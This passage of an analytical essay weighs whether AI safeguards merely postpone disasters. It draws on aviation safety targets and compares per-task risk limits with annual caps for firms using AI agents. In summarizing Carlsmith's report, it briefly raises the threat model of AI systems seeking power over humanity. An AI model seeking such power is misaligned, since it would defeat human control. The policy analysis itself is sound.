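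A third group of replies appeals to effects beyond the first failure. People may learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one, or the benefits of AI before the disaster may outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues consider the first hope insufficient and the second a gamble. They find another reply harder to dismiss. In it, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack far worse, because that attack will now hit the town. We should obviously save the village anyway, so minimizing the first disaster is a poor substitute for minimizing total harm.

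They accept the example but doubt that it fits AI. The example assumes that the later attacks will happen whatever we do, but a superintelligent AI might ignore humanity, and AI that seems safe might attract investment and bring the disaster forward. This appeal to uncertainty is somewhat at odds with their first premise, although that premise requires only 10,000 deaths, not the end of humanity.

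Their argument is a good reason to be suspicious of a safeguard that only delays a failure while the stakes rise, but it does not show that most safety measures are like that. They exempt aircraft maintenance checklists, for example. They say checklists may have led to bigger planes and deadlier crashes, but that the benefits of mass travel clearly outweigh an occasional crash. They distrust this same weighing of benefits against disasters when it is applied to AI. The difference is the size of the worst case, and they admit they would worry more about a vehicle carrying millions of people.

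Joseph Carlsmith also uses the example of planes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems might take power from humanity. He points out that people may use a technology more or less depending on how safe it is. If planes crashed often, people would not fly. This adjustment limits the total harm from a dangerous technology, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume that AI grows more powerful until it fails. Carlsmith divides the task of preventing such power-seeking into making a system behave well on some range of inputs and keeping it within that range. A system that behaves well on a wider range needs less restriction. Better safety therefore invites wider use, which should narrow again after a visible failure.

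This adjustment works only if people see failures in time to change what they do. A traveler can read about a crash and cancel a flight. If the first failure were irreparable, people would have to respond to tests and near misses, which are easier to dismiss.

### What happened when flying became safer

A fatal plane crash falls between the example firm's lost orders and the end of humanity. Nobody can repair the loss, but airlines keep flying and investigators learn from the crash. Trammell observes that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

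Safer planes led to more flying, as Noland observed. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) noted that the rate of fatal accidents had fallen dramatically between 1950 and 1970 but had been flat for two decades. Traffic kept growing, so a constant rate meant more crashes. Boeing projected that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost weekly by 2015 unless the rate fell. The commission recommended cutting the American rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within ten years.

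US commercial aircraft flew 8 million hours in 1982 and nearly 18 million in 1999, and were forecast to fly more than 24 million in 2007. In *Aviation Safety* (2000), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that fatal commercial accidents would rise from 6 a year in the mid-1990s to 9 by 2007 if the accident rate stayed the same.

The acceptable accident rate should fall as an activity grows, even for someone who cares only about net benefit, because growth makes safety a better investment. A new cockpit warning system costs about as much to develop whether 270 million people fly each year or 800 million, but it saves three times as many lives in the second case. Keeping the old rate in 2007 would therefore have been unacceptable, even though passengers would have faced the same risk per flight as before and more flights would have meant more benefit if each was worth its risk.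 The same reasoning applies to a developer whose agent has ten times as many users as last year.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, adopted the commission's fivefold cut for commercial flights. It chose a cap on the total number of fatal accidents for general aviation, which covers most other civilian flying, from balloons to corporate jets. The US Department of Transportation's *Performance and Accountability Report* for 2007 gives the results.

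| | Commercial aviation | General aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Rate | Total |
| Limit for 2007 | 0.010 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures | 331 fatal accidents |
| Preliminary result | 0.022 | 314 |
| Outcome | Missed | Met |

Safety improved more than the table suggests, even though the target was missed. The commercial accident rate had fallen by 57% since 1997, so traffic would have had to grow 2.3 times for the total number of accidents to return to its 1997 level. The commission expected passengers to rise from a little over 500 million to a little over 800 million. With that growth, total accidents would have fallen by about 30%.

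The target the FAA met was much easier. Its original cap for 2007 was 350 accidents, and GAO complained that the interim cap of 379 was higher than the 354 accidents in 1999. A cap above the current total requires no improvement. The FAA later tightened the limit to 331, but a fall in the total still couldn't show whether pilots had become safer or had flown less.

In 2008, the FAA replaced both measures with deaths per 100 million people on board commercial flights, because the old rate gave a crash with one death the same weight as a crash with hundreds. That is a good reason, but by then the department had already admitted that it would miss the old target again. The improvement looks much better on a measure of fatality risk, which FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

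The safety target for general aviation changed from a total to a rate in 2009. *Detailed Information on the FAA Aviation Safety Assessment* explains that the total did not reflect how much people flew. A rate is harder to measure, however. FAA's *Portfolio of Goals FY 2009* describes the number of accidents as a simple count with no statistical issues, whereas flight hours have to come from a survey. Both kinds of flying now had rate targets, which can improve while total deaths rise. For scheduled passenger flights worldwide, Werfelman (2024) reports that the risk of dying has halved every decade for five decades, so total deaths would have risen only if traffic had more than doubled each decade.

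Even in aviation, disasters are too rare for one year's deaths to show how safe it is. The first result on the FAA's new commercial measure was 0.42 deaths per 100 million people on board, against a limit of 8.7. With 800 million people on board, one crash that killed 150 would have raised the rate to about 19. The FAA therefore also tracks events that come before accidents, such as near-collisions on runways, and shares safety data with airlines that account for 99% of American commercial operations. Firms that use AI agents could similarly pool records of blocked commands that would have permanently destroyed data.

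### A cap on the total or a limit per task

One of Trammell's suggestions is to support policies that raise S while capping C. In his model with k at 1, holding C at 1 while S rises from 2 to 4 lifts survival from 61% to 78%. The cap reduces the lab's expected utility to 1.56, from the 1.89 it would get by raising C further.

The example firm might face a limit per task, which forbids any task with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of an irreversible loss, or a cap that holds its total chance of such a loss to 1% a year. The table compares the two rules as safeguards improve, assuming that the firm has 2,400 database tasks a year and delegates as many as the rule allows.

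| Chance of an irreversible loss per task | Tasks under the limit per task | Yearly risk | Tasks under the cap | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0 | 0% | 500 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,400 | 2.4% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 2,400 | 1.2% | 2,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 400,000 | 2,400 | 0.6% | 2,400 | 0.6% |

Under the limit per task, a safer agent can suddenly take the firm from no risk to 2.4% a year. Under the cap, the firm uses every improvement to give the agent more work, until there is none left to add. This offsets the safety gain completely, much as Wilde predicted, except that a rule, rather than people's tastes, sets the level of risk. Supporters of such a cap have to accept that, while it binds, better safeguards will lead to more work without reducing harm.

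If each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an event, the cap makes the firm give up 1,400 tasks a year, worth $56,000 after ordinary losses, and cuts its yearly risk of an event by 1.4 percentage points. The cap is therefore worth having if an event costs more than $4 million, the same threshold as for the tasks themselves.

A limit per task is easier to run because a developer can test each type of task once and firms needn't coordinate. But it doesn't account for the value of the work. It forbids a single job worth $1 million at a risk of 1 in 50,000 while permitting thousands of jobs worth $61 each, each with half that risk. A firm can also get around the limit by splitting one risky job into ten tasks that each pass.

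Caps are harder to set for a whole industry. If 1,000 firms each stay within a 1% annual risk limit, the industry will still have about ten events a year. Holding the industry to one event a year would leave each firm only 100 tasks, and somebody would have to decide whether all firms deserve the same share. Tradable permits would move the tasks to the firms that value them most, but a regulator would have to track every firm's tasks and make room for new firms.

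A regulator also cannot enforce such a cap by counting disasters, as the FAA did with its 331 accidents, because even one is too many. It has to limit the expected number, which depends on a risk estimate that could be badly wrong. Suppose the true chance of an irreversible loss is 1 in 10,000 per task instead of 1 in 100,000. A firm that keeps to 1,000 tasks a year then has a nearly 10% chance of such a loss. If it runs 2,400 tasks under the per-task limit, the chance is 21%. Directly limiting the number of tasks, or the number of records an agent can reach, contains the damage from a wrong estimate.

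A cap can also increase the total risk if it covers only the agent. Suppose employees do by hand the 1,400 tasks that the firm may no longer delegate, and each task has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss. Those tasks would add 2.8 percentage points to the agent's remaining 1% risk. The firm would face a total risk of about 3.8% a year, compared with 2.4% if it had delegated everything.
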